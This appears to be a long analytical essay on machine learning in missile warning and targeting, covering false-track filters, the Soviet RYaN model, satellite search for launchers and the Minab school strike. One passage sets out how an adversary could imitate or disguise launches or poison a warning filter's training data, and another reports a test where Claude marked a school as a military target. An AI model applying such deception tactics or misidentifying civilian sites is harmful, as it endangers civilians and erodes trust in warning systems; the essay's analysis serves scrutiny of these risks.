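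The filter may be running without any publicity, or it may have been overtaken by the Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE), a larger project that replaces the software around it. The 11th Space Warning Squadron at Buckley accepted FORGE's second delivery for operations on 23 September 2025, according to Space Operations Command. The squadron had received the hardware in April 2024, and the second delivery added the software that processes satellite data.

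Space Systems Command divides FORGE into four parts. The first is the framework, a secure computing platform that Raytheon helped build. The second is the processing applications, which SciTec, a small company, developed to run on the framework and turn raw sensor data into tracks. The other two are a system for controlling the satellites and a set of relay stations on the ground. The government owns the design, and the parts are separate enough that it can replace one company's application with another's. A filter like Northrop Grumman's could in principle become another application, but neither command mentions it in its announcement.

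SciTec (2025) claims that its software uses machine learning at every stage of processing and that this is "dramatically increasing the sensitivity of the system", so that crews detect fainter missiles earlier and follow them for longer. The company has given no figures. In *A major overhaul is coming in software for missile warning*, a sponsored Breaking Defense interview, SciTec executive David Simenc said that he could not go into detail, but that the company won the work in a year-long competition that the government judged on hard data and blind testing. Blind testing is a better method than a developer's own proof of concept, since competitors can't tune their software to answers they have not seen. The results would be stronger evidence than any of the published claims, but they have not been released.

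More sensitive sensors produce more false tracks. Simenc said that the newer satellites produce "more detections, more tracks, more false alarms" than the old ones, and Stengel said much the same when he explained why the filter was necessary. Both men were promoting a remedy, but a detector that responds to fainter heat will also respond to more fires, flares and reflections. If new sensors produce five times as many false tracks, a filter that removes 80% of them leaves the crew with the same number as before.

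Four larger satellites, two in geosynchronous and two in polar orbit, will replace the six in the current missile-warning system, according to Breaking Defense's *First Next-Gen OPIR missile warning launch pushed to 2026* (2025), while the Space Force adds many more in lower orbits. Defense Daily's *Firefly Aerospace Says Space Systems Command Using FORGE for WFOV Satellite* reports that FORGE already takes in data from an experimental satellite with a wide field of view. The builders finished the first of the four new satellites in January 2026. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) put its launch no earlier than October and reported that testers had found so many anomalies in the software for its main sensor that the subcontractor began working around the clock to fix them.

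Each new sensor also makes some of the old training data less useful. A more sensitive camera in a different orbit produces tracks with different brightness, timing and errors, even for the same missile. Engineers can adjust the old recordings to resemble the new ones, or simulate the new sensor, but they can't be sure how well this has worked until the new sensor has recorded a good number of real launches.

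It is also unclear which crews now rely on FORGE. Simenc told Breaking Defense he expected crews who warn troops in the field to receive the software in 2024, and crews who warn of an attack on the United States to receive it in 2026. If the September 2025 delivery was the one he expected in 2024, it was late. SciTec promised four more major deliveries by October 2027. It matters which crews use the software because STRATCOM tolerates more false reports in warnings to troops, so software that performs well in that role may not meet the stricter standard for warning of an attack on the United States.

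### Five seconds from sensor to alert

The Pentagon's next step would go well beyond filtering. In September 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit, which buys technology from commercial companies, requested proposals for a new tool. *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* says the tool should combine live video, satellite images, radar and other sensor data, maps and classified intelligence reports into a constantly updated picture of threats from missiles and in space. It should also attribute events to particular actors and predict "threat behaviors far beyond the capabilities of human analysis alone". Proposals were due on 24 September, and the tool exists only as a list of requirements so far.

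The tool must display data within five seconds of receiving it, and the unit would prefer two. It must handle 20 to 30 megabytes a minute normally and bursts of up to 5 gigabytes, roughly 200 times as much. Companies that can stay under two seconds during such a burst have an advantage, which makes sense because data would arrive fastest during an attack.

The unit asks for "high-confidence notifications" and significant improvements over existing systems, but it sets no equivalent number for accuracy, such as a maximum false alarm rate or miss rate. It requires companies to document their algorithms, training data and test data so that the government can evaluate them, and to show where each piece of evidence came from. These requirements are useful. For instance, if an intelligence report about a launch was based on the satellite detection, a record of its origin would let an analyst see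 that the two are not independent evidence. But companies will first demonstrate their tools in an unclassified setting, presumably without the secret missile signatures on which real performance depends.

A five-second limit may not help a president much. Blair's timetable allows about three minutes between the satellites' detection and the crews' first report. People presumably spend most of that time assessing what they see, and a faster display does little to shorten it. To save minutes rather than seconds, the tool would have to do part of the assessment itself.

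The unit wants alerts that can support an analyst in the loop, a "human-on-the-loop", or automated workflows. A system with a human on the loop acts unless a person stops it. An automated workflow runs without a person, and the tool is meant to connect directly to other machines for this purpose.

How worrying that is depends on what the other machines do. If an alert turns a second satellite towards a suspicious hot spot, a false alarm wastes a few seconds of viewing time, and waiting for a person's approval isn't worth the delay. Military Times discusses the tool mainly as an aid to missile defence, where crews must decide quickly when to fire expensive interceptors. In that setting, a false alarm wastes a scarce weapon. Nothing in the request concerns launching nuclear weapons, but automatic steps short of launch can still alarm an adversary. An airborne command post took off in June 1980,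 and an adversary who sees such a takeoff can't tell whether a person or a program ordered it.

The confidence scores could also mislead operators. Suppose that developers test a model on a set in which half the tracks are missiles, and that nine in ten of the tracks it scores at 90% are real. In daily operations, with 1,200 false tracks for each real one, Bayes' rule implies that fewer than 1% of the tracks with that score would be real. The model works as well as before, but its scores assume that missiles are as common as false tracks. Developers can correct for this if they know the true mix, but that mix changes in a war, and an operator who sees "90%" on a screen cannot tell which mix the developers assumed.

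### Missiles the software has never seen

A nuclear attack would probably look unlike anything in the Space Force's logs. Stengel accepted that new weapons are a problem, telling C4ISRNET that developers have to update the training scenarios when another country modifies or introduces a missile. This leaves a gap between the weapon's first launch and the update, and a country could keep a new missile untested or unused until a surprise attack.

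Missile engines are changing too. The new American satellites have to detect boosters that are "faster burning and dimmer", according to ASDNews' *1st Next-Gen GEO-Based Missile Warning Satellite* (2025), a reprint of the manufacturer's announcement. A dim plume is harder to separate from its background, and a short burn gives the software fewer observations for working out speed and heading. Both make a real missile look more like the tracks a filter discards.

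Even a familiar type of missile may behave differently in a war than in tests. Countries usually test their missiles one at a time, from a handful of ranges towards a handful of target areas. *Blog archive*, on Pavel Podvig's website Russian strategic nuclear forces, lists a recent launch of a mobile Yars missile from Plesetsk, in northern Russia. In a war, Russia might launch the same type of missile from a forest road hundreds of kilometres away, on a different heading and along with many others. The Space Force has not said whether location or direction is among the dozens of features the filter uses, but if either is, the filter may have learned to associate Russian missiles with test ranges.

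Advocates of the filter can reply that real attacks with non-nuclear missiles are now common enough to test it on. Lockheed Martin's *First Next-Gen GEO-Based Missile Warning Satellite Successfully Completes Environmental Testing* (2025) reports that the current satellites detected hundreds of missiles fired at Israel in 2024. The company built the satellites and has an interest in praising them, but the attacks are not in doubt, and they happened after the Space Force published the filter's results. If the filter kept 300 of those missiles as well as the original 83 real events, the upper limit on its miss rate would fall from 3.6% to 0.8%. That would be strong evidence for missiles of the same kind, fired in salvos by a country at war. It would be weaker evidence for an intercontinental missile, which has several stages and burns for longer, or for one launched from a submarine in an ocean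 where the satellites rarely detect launches.

Deliberate deception is harder to test for, because the deceiver adapts. Researchers who fool image classifiers usually do it by altering a few pixels and watching how the output changes. An adversary of the missile warning system has neither advantage. It would have to change the heat that a satellite sees from orbit, and it would not normally learn what score the filter gave. Still, there are at least three ways to try:

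- **Imitating a launch.** Cheap rocket motors produce genuine plumes. Firing many at once could fill the screens with tracks that deserve attention and use up the crew's time.
- **Disguising a launch.** An adversary could alter a missile's fuel or flight path so that its track resembles something the filter rejects. This is costly, and without feedback the designers would be guessing.
- **Spoiling the training data.** If developers retrain the filter on new logs, an adversary could repeat some harmless activity that looks like its future attack until crews, and then the filter, treat it as routine.

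The last of these is a new form of an old tactic, since armies have long used repeated exercises to make an enemy stop reacting. Human crews are vulnerable to it too, but one retrained filter would affect every crew at once. Automation could also give an attacker feedback it now lacks. If alerts trigger visible actions, such as moving a satellite or switching on a radar, an adversary can launch a rocket and watch the response.

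The satellites also send down their raw data, so a track that the filter discards need not be lost. If a radar later detects the missile, software can search the infrared record for its launch. This also gives developers a correctly labelled example of the filter's worst kind of mistake. But in Blair's timetable the radar detection comes about ten minutes after launch, so the raw data would be more reliably useful for retraining the filter than for warning of the attack.

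The developers can get a benefit sooner by setting the filter to reject only the tracks that it scores as most certainly harmless, though this would save less work. A filter that removed half the false tracks would still leave 600 per real event, but it would be less likely to reject a real missile that looks slightly unusual. The developers could also have the filter always pass certain tracks to the operator, such as those that resemble nothing in the training data. Groups of tracks that start within a minute of one another could be treated the same way, because a mass attack is the most important event for the system to detect. Each exemption would give the operator more work, and the exemption for groups would add the most when many missiles are already in flight.

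Stengel's version of the filter shows doubtful tracks to the operator with a warning attached, which in theory makes it the most cautious of these designs. In practice, its safety also depends on human behaviour, because operators who see many such warnings in a day may stop examining the tracks carefully.

### Russian and Chinese warning systems

The American system has more data than it can comfortably handle, but Russia's may have too little. Russia's current warning satellites, called Tundra, are part of a system known as EKS or Kupol. Hendrickx's *EKS* describes the system as satellites in high elliptical and geosynchronous orbits, together with their ground stations and launchers. The full system should have ten satellites. Podvig, in *Space segment of Russia's early-warning system* (Russian strategic nuclear forces, 2025), counted three working satellites in March 2025 and thought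 they might not cover the northern hemisphere reliably. NV's *Russia loses most of its missile-warning satellite group* (2025) puts the minimum for a working system at four.

By December he thought that only one of the three satellites might still be working. He reported in Russian strategic nuclear forces' *The space segment of the Russian early-warning system* (2025) that the other two had stopped making the small manoeuvres that keep a satellite in its proper orbit. He partly withdrew his conclusion within days, in Russian strategic nuclear forces' *Russian early-warning satellites may not be dead yet* (2026), after colleagues questioned it. The older Oko satellites had to hold their orbits precisely to detect missiles against the background of space, so the manoeuvres were a good guide to whether they were working. Tundra satellites apparently look straight down at the Earth and can drift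 further without losing their view. A Tundra satellite that has stopped correcting its orbit may therefore still work, and outsiders can't currently tell whether it does.

Russia has managed without such satellites before. Podvig's index records that it had lost all of them by February 2015, nine months before the first Tundra launch. Without them, the first warning of an attack comes from ground radars, which can't detect a missile until it rises above their horizon. Leaders lose several minutes of warning and can't check one kind of sensor against another. Outside observers even have to guess at parts of the radar network. In *Russian early-warning radar network in 2026* (Russian strategic nuclear forces, 2026), Podvig could not establish whether a new radar at Olenegorsk, in the far north-west, had started work or whether the old one beside it had stopped.

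A machine-learning filter would not help in a region that no satellite covers. But if Russia restores its satellite fleet, it will face the same problem as the United States, because a sensor that looks down at the Earth detects fires and sunlit clouds as well as missiles. Little is public about the software Russia uses to tell them apart, and the Russian government does not publish a count of false tracks, as the Space Force does.

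Even less is public about China. President Vladimir Putin said in 2019 that Russia was helping China to build a missile warning system, and the Pentagon's annual reports on Chinese forces describe infrared warning satellites and large ground radars. There is no public information on how often these raise false alarms or what part AI plays in them. Podvig's index includes one measure that needs no AI, a Russian plan from October 2010 to exchange launch notifications with China. A crew that knows a test is due can recognise the launch, and the developers of a classifier can use its track as a reliably labelled example.

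## Operation RYaN, the Soviet computer model for predicting an attack

From 1981, Soviet intelligence officers in many countries looked for signs that the United States was preparing a nuclear first strike. They called the operation RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". The KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, wanted strategic warning, days before any launch. It wanted a computer to combine the evidence because there was too much for analysts to assess by hand.

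Russia keeps most of the KGB's archives closed, so the history of RYaN comes from other sources. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain, smuggled out some of the KGB's instructions and published them with the historian Christopher Andrew. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Project RYaN* contains translated files from the Stasi, the East German security service, which worked on the project with the KGB. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, gives the fullest description of the computer. The US government released it in 2015 with many passages blacked out.

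### What the computer calculated

The KGB built its model in the mid-1970s to measure the "correlation of forces", the Soviet term for the overall balance of power between the two sides. According to the board, the KGB told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that it could no longer judge this balance without a computer. The database held 40,000 items, each with a weight. About 200 KGB employees kept it up to date, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force and currency reserves. Nobody has published the weights, but the developers reportedly chose factors they thought had been decisive in the Second World War.

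The program reduced all this to one number, which rated Soviet power on a scale where American power was 100. The KGB reported this number to the Politburo once a month. KGB experts believed that the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at 60, preferred 70, and considered 40 critical. By 1984 the score was 45.

The score of 45 measured Soviet power relative to American power, which was fixed at 100, and was not a probability. The analysts linked the score to war by assuming that a United States with decisive superiority might be inclined to attack. Evidence that American leaders had no such intention could not improve the score. If American power grew by an eighth while Soviet power stayed the same, the score would fall from 45 to 40, even if American forces had not moved.

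If the score had fallen below 40, the KGB and the military would have told the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. A partly censored sentence in the review says the Soviet Union would then have attacked first within a few weeks, but the censor removed the words identifying who claimed this. The board found no evidence that the Politburo had made any such plan, and it could not tell how much the score influenced the Politburo's thinking. It suspected that a number appealed to the Politburo's members because nearly all of them had trained as engineers.

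Sources also disagree about whether the computer was working. The board dates its first use to 1979. The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), argues from Stasi files that RYaN was still a research project in late 1983. That October, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of the KGB's foreign intelligence, told the Stasi that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". Both accounts could be right if the name covered two projects. The KGB may already have been running the model of national power while its researchers were still designing a system to process signs of an imminent attack.

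### The signs that officers looked for

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of his officers that the new American administration was actively preparing for war. He gave a special institute within the KGB until November to decide what evidence to collect. The institute asked for more time but did not get it. Some officers abroad thought the requirements were badly conceived because they had been rushed.

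The instructions grew more detailed over time. In a February 1983 directive, the KGB told its stations in NATO countries how to report on preparations for an attack. Unredacted (2014) calls this directive the most comprehensive account of RYaN. The KGB estimated that seven to ten days would pass between NATO's preliminary decision to attack and the strike, and that nuclear consultations among the NATO allies were probably one of the stages of immediate preparation.

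By November 1984 the KGB had a catalogue of indicators. The signs in the table come from Miles's list, and the ordinary explanations were added as illustrations.

| Kind of evidence | Signs to report | Ordinary explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Political and military | Full car parks at government offices; officials leaving dinners abruptly; more maintenance on missiles | A budget deadline; a domestic scandal; a scheduled overhaul |
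| Intelligence | More Western agents in the East; embassies destroying papers in bulk | A spying campaign; an office move |
| Civil defence | Blood drives; inspections of fallout shelters; museums closing to move their exhibits | A shortage at hospitals; an annual check; building work |
| Economic | Large transfers to Swiss banks; mass slaughter of livestock | A tax change; an outbreak of disease |

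The KGB and its allies did not settle the final list of 292 indicators until 1986, the year of the Stasi's *Report on Development and Achieved State of Work Regarding Early Recognition* (1986). In late 1983, it was still unresolved how to weigh the indicators against each other.

According to the archive's summary of Wolf (1984), in *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem*, the designers wanted "objective" indicators that an enemy would find hard to manipulate. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence, thought RYaN a waste of time. The number of cars in a car park is objective in that two observers will agree on it, but an accurate count doesn't show how often the car park is full for some other reason.

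### How ordinary events became evidence

None of the officers who reported on politics from the KGB's London station believed an attack was imminent. They reported signs of one anyway, because headquarters had asked for them. The station reported a local campaign for blood donors because it matched an item on headquarters' list of signs, and in March 1984 headquarters praised the report as especially interesting. The same month the station used a British newspaper as the source for a top-priority cable, marked "of strategic importance", about a cruise missile exercise at the Greenham Common air base.

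The board describes the result as a self-reinforcing cycle, in which the leaders' fears produced more reports, which increased those fears. KGB stations usually left their specific sources out of reports, so headquarters could not easily tell whether a report came from a well-placed agent or a newspaper. It also could not tell whether two alarming reports came from the same article.

From February 1983, stations had to report every two weeks even if they had found nothing. This part of the design was sound, because headquarters could have learned from the reports what a normal fortnight looked like. But the London station often failed to send them, and Moscow had to keep sending reminders. If a station reports blood drives but not quiet weeks, headquarters will overestimate how unusual a blood drive is.

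Better reporting would have solved only half of the problem. Under Bayes' rule, the strength of a sign depends on how much more often it appears before an attack than at other times. The KGB could have measured how often blood drives happen at other times by counting them in London for a few years. It could not measure how often they precede a nuclear first strike, because nobody had ever prepared such a strike against a country able to retaliate. The precedent Soviet commanders had in mind was the German invasion of 1941, a single case in which millions of soldiers massed at a border, which a missile attack does not require. The weights were therefore guesses, and only an actual attack could have provided the data to correct them.

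### Five signs with one cause

Even well-chosen weights give a wrong answer if the signs depend on one another. Suppose, as an invented example, that an attack is being prepared in 1 fortnight out of 10,000. An embassy watches for five signs: lit windows at the defence ministry, a full car park, cancelled leave, heavy radio traffic and convoys leaving a base. Each sign appears in 80% of fortnights when an attack is being prepared and in 10% of the others, so each is eight times as likely before an attack.

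If all five signs appear in the same fortnight, a program that treats them as independent multiplies the odds of an attack by eight for each sign, or by 32,768 in total. The starting odds were 1 to 9,999, so the program calculates the chance of an attack as about 77%.

Now suppose that when no attack is being prepared, all five signs have the same cause, a military exercise, and that one takes place in 10% of fortnights. During an exercise, people work late, fill the car park, lose their leave, talk on the radio and drive out in convoys. Suppose also that real preparations produce either all five signs or none. Once the embassy has seen the lit windows, the other four signs add no information. Together, the five signs multiply the odds of an attack by eight, which makes its probability about 0.08%, or 1 in 1,250. The program's answer was nearly a thousand times too high, even though all its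 inputs were correct.

Adding indicators makes this error worse. With a sixth sign of the same kind, the program's estimate would rise to 96%, while the true figure would still be 0.08%. This is another form of the common-cause failure in the satellite and radar example. It is harder to avoid here because engineers can trace the cables that two sensors share, but outsiders cannot trace the shared causes of a foreign government's actions in the same way.

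### Able Archer 83

Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise held from 7 to 11 November 1983, could have set off many of RYaN's indicators at once. NATO rehearsed its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons every year, but the board found that the 1983 exercise differed from earlier ones. NATO tested new release procedures and simulated moving its forces from normal readiness to general alert, and some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. According to the National Security Archive, the larger series of exercises to which Able Archer belonged included a radio-silent airlift of 19,000 American soldiers to Europe. NATO also practised consultation over nuclear release, which the KGB had singled out as a warning sign in its February directive.

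According to the board, the Soviet military reacted by putting air units in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert and using helicopters to carry nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them, and the air force suspended all flights except intelligence missions from 4 to 10 November. KGB headquarters sent a telegram asking its stations in Western Europe to report on the alert status of American bases. The board had "little doubt" that the Soviets were genuinely worried, but found it hard to gauge how worried they were. American intelligence had detected no large-scale preparations for war.

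Miles rejects the idea that war was close. He traces most versions of the story to Gordievsky's recollections and notes that nobody has found the telegram in the archives. East German and Czechoslovak intelligence understood that they were watching an exercise, and the Czechoslovak report gave it barely more than a page. The Politburo met on 15 November to discuss domestic matters, and Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member, later said the exercise never came to its attention. Miles also points out that the General Staff had immediately accepted Petrov's verdict on the September alarm, which would be odd if commanders expected an attack. *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?* (Colom Piella, 2024) likewise concludes that the usual view of RYaN as central to the crisis is probably wrong.

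Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Retired officials have reasons to deny that they panicked, and allied intelligence services did not necessarily know what Soviet commanders thought. Miles argues that frightened commanders would have kept the Warsaw Pact's alert in place, but that it was lifted on 9 November, just as the exercise reached the use of nuclear weapons. This argument fails if the board is right that flights were suspended until the 10th and the alert was over by the 11th.

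The case for a near-war is weaker still, because no Soviet document or witness shows that leaders seriously considered striking first. Local commanders may well have raised readiness out of real concern while the Politburo discussed other things. *A Cold War Conundrum*, a study by the CIA historian Fischer, concludes that the war scare "was for real", but Soviet fear of the United States in those years is much better documented than a crisis in that week. There is also no evidence that a RYaN score caused the alert. RYaN shows how evidence of an attack can become corrupted, but not how leaders respond when a computer predicts one.

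Leonard Perroots, the head of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, may have made the most useful decision of the week when he saw the Soviet alert and advised against raising American readiness in response. Raising it would have given the Soviets another real sign of preparation for war, one that their own precautions had caused.

### Which faults were Soviet

Much of the bad reporting arose because KGB officers had to report things they did not believe and headquarters rewarded them for alarming news. A program that counts vehicles in satellite photographs is not subject to these pressures, and it can record quiet days as thoroughly as busy ones.

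American analysts worked under much freer conditions and made a different mistake. In 1984 they told the president that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. The board found that the analysts had reached this firm conclusion by explaining away the facts that did not fit. It recommended that analysts present each plausible explanation with a rough probability and an estimate of the harm from wrongly rejecting it. Software could present its results the same way, instead of as a single score.

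The lack of past attacks is a problem for any country and any method. With years of data, an anomaly detector could reliably identify an unusual fortnight, but somebody would still have to guess how a first strike begins, as the KGB did, to estimate the probability of an attack. Machine learning can be used to find that lit windows and full car parks are correlated in peacetime, which would correct the error in the invented example, but not to find whether they would be correlated before a real attack.

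More data of the same kind would not help much either, because an exercise and an attack disguised as one produce nearly the same signs. Analysts need evidence that would differ between the two, such as a real order to release nuclear weapons. Miles cites Geli Batenin of the Soviet General Staff, who said that Soviet listeners monitored the circuits NATO would use for such an order and believed they would recognise a real one.

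## Finding missile launchers and attack preparations in satellite images

KGB officers counted lit windows and parked cars because they could not see into American missile bases. Satellites can photograph the bases, but they now produce far more images than analysts can examine, so governments want software to do the first search. The software might find launchers leaving their garages or a new launch site, and so give strategic warning before anything is fired. An attacker could also use the results to target those launchers and sites.

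### How a neural network searches a coastline

A detailed published example is now old and concerns anti-aircraft missiles rather than nuclear ones. *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (Marcum, Davis and colleagues, 2017) reports a search of about 88,600 square kilometres of south-eastern China and compares how long people took with and without software.

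The team used a convolutional neural network, an image classifier that passes small grids of numbers, called filters, over the pixels. After training, some filters respond to edges and curves, and others to arrangements of them, such as a ring of launch pads joined by a road. The team took a network already trained on 1.2 million ordinary photographs and retrained it on 94 Chinese missile sites outside the search area. Because 94 is very few, they mirrored, rotated and shifted the pictures to make nearly 900,000 versions in all. For examples without missile sites, they used pictures of the ground five kilometres from each site.

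The search then had four steps:

1. Software cut the imagery into 19.7 million square tiles, 256 metres on a side. Neighbouring tiles overlapped by three quarters, so a site that straddled the edge of one tile would fall well inside another.
2. The network scored each tile for its resemblance to a missile site. Only 9,278 tiles scored 99% or more.
3. A clustering program merged high-scoring tiles that lay close together, because a real site should appear in several overlapping tiles. It discarded those that stood alone and ranked the remaining 2,079 candidates.
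4. A person looked at each candidate on a screen and pressed a key to accept or reject it.

The area contained 16 sites, including two that were missing from the public list the team started with.

| | Three students, no network | Four novices, with network | Two experienced analysts, with network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for the same area | 57 hours | 42 minutes | 43 minutes |
| Real sites found by each person | 12, 14, 15 | 11, 14, 15, 15 | 15, 15 |
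| False sites accepted by each person | 2, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The novices who used the network were about as accurate as the students who worked without it, although the novices had no practice with satellite images and the students had about 700 hours. However, the groups were small, and one of the experienced analysts was an author of the study. The time saved counts only human labour, and the computers needed about 13 hours to score the tiles.

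Only 15 of the 2,079 candidates were real, a precision of 0.7%. Human review raised precision to about 95%. The network helped by ruling out more than 99% of the land, so people did not have to search it.

All six people who used the network missed the same site. The network had given it a score of 99.999%, but no neighbouring tile passed the threshold, so the clustering program discarded it before anyone saw it. A missile-track filter that hides tracks from its operators could fail in the same way.

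The network's error rate also depended heavily on the terrain. It flagged nine candidates per 1,000 square kilometres in one block of the search area and 62 in another. In tests on labelled pictures, it had wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless tiles at the same threshold, but in the real search it flagged fewer than 0.05% of all tiles. If the rate had instead been thirty times higher than in the tests, the reviewers would have had to look at much of the coast themselves.

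### Why mobile launchers are harder to find

Marcum and colleagues trained their network to recognise missile sites rather than the missiles themselves. They counted a site as valid if the layout of its launch pads was visible, even if the pads were empty, because crews routinely move the missiles and a single photograph often can't show whether a site is in use. *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion* (2020) builds on this work with separate detectors for launch pads, launcher vehicles and missiles, trained on sharper images.

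A truck carrying a nuclear missile is much smaller than a launch site. At the one-metre resolution of the 2017 study, a site 250 metres across covers tens of thousands of pixels, while a truck 20 metres long and three wide covers about 60. The truck may also be under trees, in a tunnel or in an ordinary-looking shed. Ordinary cameras can't photograph the ground through cloud or in darkness. Radar satellites can produce images in both conditions, but these are harder to interpret.

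Computing speed is a smaller obstacle. *Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (2020) describes a system that searched 119,000 square kilometres for gas wells in two hours, and adding processors makes it proportionally faster. North Korea is about that size. But a gas well will still be there next week, whereas a launcher that drives off at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 140 square kilometres after ten minutes, and within 5,000 after an hour. Roads narrow this down, but the search still has to be repeated often, and each repetition brings new false hits:

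false hits per day = false hits per square kilometre × area × searches per day

The 2017 search produced about 0.023 false candidates per square kilometre. At that rate, one search of North Korea would produce about 2,800, and hourly searches would produce 67,000 a day. Reviewing a day's candidates at the novices' pace of just over a second each would take nearly 23 hours, which three people could cover in shifts. But the novices accepted about one false candidate in every 2,750, and at that error rate the reviewers would report about 24 nonexistent launchers a day. In China, which is 80 times larger, the figure would be nearly 2,000.

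Software can reduce these numbers by ignoring anything that also appears in the previous day's image, such as a farm with a circular yard. That leaves things that have moved, most of which are ordinary traffic. A network trained to detect something as small as a truck would probably also make more mistakes per square kilometre than one trained to detect a whole missile site.

Decoys are designed to look like launchers, so a better classifier may only assign a good decoy a higher probability of being a launcher. The US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993) found no firm proof that aircraft had destroyed any of Iraq's mobile Scud launchers in 1991, rather than decoys, trucks and other objects that resembled them.

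There appears to be no published test from 2025 or 2026 of AI searching satellite images for missile launchers, and the more recent public figures are for other tasks. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), Defense Department data show that Maven, the Pentagon's main targeting software, correctly identifies objects about 60% of the time. Ihor Matviyuk, whose company builds semi-autonomous drones in Ukraine, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged.

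### From a secret prototype to the war with Iran

The US military has been working on launcher searches since at least 2018, when Reuters' *Deep in the Pentagon, a Secret AI Program* (2018) revealed several classified programmes to anticipate launches of nuclear-capable missiles and track mobile launchers in North Korea and elsewhere. According to BGR's summary of the story, the government proposed tripling one programme's budget to $83 million, and a pilot project focused on North Korea. Phil Stewart, a Reuters correspondent, told Texas Standard's *The Pentagon will use artificial intelligence to find nuclear missiles* that one early prototype had some success. He compared the work to long-range weather forecasting and expected it to need years of advances before anyone trusted it in a war room. The military has not published the prototype's error rates or said what became of it.

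Military planners call attempts to stop a missile before it is fired "left of launch", because earlier events are on the left of a timeline. The methods include bombing the launcher, jamming its communications and hacking the computers that control it. President Donald Trump's January 2025 order for a national missile shield, later named Golden Dome, called for ways to defeat missile attacks before launch as well as in flight.

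Bombing a missile launcher before it fires requires much better evidence than warning of an attack, because hitting the wrong truck may kill people or start the war the strike was meant to prevent.

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 showed how fast targeting can be with AI. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Palantir, a data-analysis company, built Maven to combine satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals on one screen. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

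The war in Iran shows that software can speed up a strike campaign, but it is weak evidence that software can find a hidden force of mobile missile launchers. Many military targets are buildings whose positions analysts have known for years. The public accounts give no figures for the mobile launchers AI found, the ones it missed or the finds that were decoys.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. More than 150 people died, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Egypt Independent reports that Iranian state media put the death toll at 168 children and 14 adults.

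The Minab school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall was built between 2013 and 2016. The best-supported explanation for the strike is that American targeting data still listed the building as part of the base. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which draws on a Bloomberg investigation, an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

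Accounts differ on AI's part in the strike. Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had found that flawed intelligence, outdated images and over-reliance on AI contributed to it. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). But in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military officials said the fault lay with people who had supplied stale data. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

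These accounts may be compatible. If Maven recommended the school because a database listed it as a naval facility, the software did not misread a photograph. Maven's users may still have trusted the recommendation too readily, especially given the pace of that first day.

Maven also includes Claude, Anthropic's language model, but reports conflict on what it did. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Neither report shows that Claude had any part in choosing the school.

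There is no public evidence on whether any program examined a recent image of the school, what Maven showed its users about the site, or whether a person checked the target and for how long. David Petraeus, a retired general, has said he believes a human made the final decision. As of 23 October 2026, the Pentagon had still not published its report. The Associated Press (2026) reported that, as of July, the government had not directly accepted blame.

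Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, later tested whether current models would recognise the school in recent satellite images. It gave several models images from 2024 and 2025 in which the wall was visible and asked them to mark military targets. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69% of trials, more often than any other model tested. Vals asked for targets in a picture that contained a real base, which may have encouraged the models to mark nearby buildings. The result suggests that recent images alone would not make such a model safe to rely on, though it does not show what happened in February.

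After the strike, US Central Command, which ran the campaign, tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Expanding the use of AI makes some sense, because comparing old and new images of every listed target is far easier for a program than searching a whole country, and it could flag changes such as a new wall or entrance. But at Minab a person had already spotted the change, so another detector would have helped only if its findings had reached the people choosing targets.

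### Chemical and biological weapons

Preparations for a chemical attack are harder to recognise from above than a missile launcher, because the trucks, tanks and protective equipment involved have many ordinary uses. In 2002 American analysts believed that Iraq was moving chemical munitions, partly because satellites had photographed more suspicious truck activity at its depots. The presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in 2005 that the apparent increase arose at least partly because satellites were photographing the depots more often. A program that counts trucks would make the same mistake unless it divided the count by the number of pictures.

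The best-known public claim to have detected real attack preparations came after the event. On 30 August 2013, the US government published an assessment of the sarin attack near Damascus nine days earlier. The government said human sources, intercepted communications and satellite data had revealed Syrian chemical weapons staff making preparations in the three days before the attack. Intelligence officials later explained that they had not followed these events in real time and had put the evidence together afterwards, so nobody had recognised it as a warning in time.

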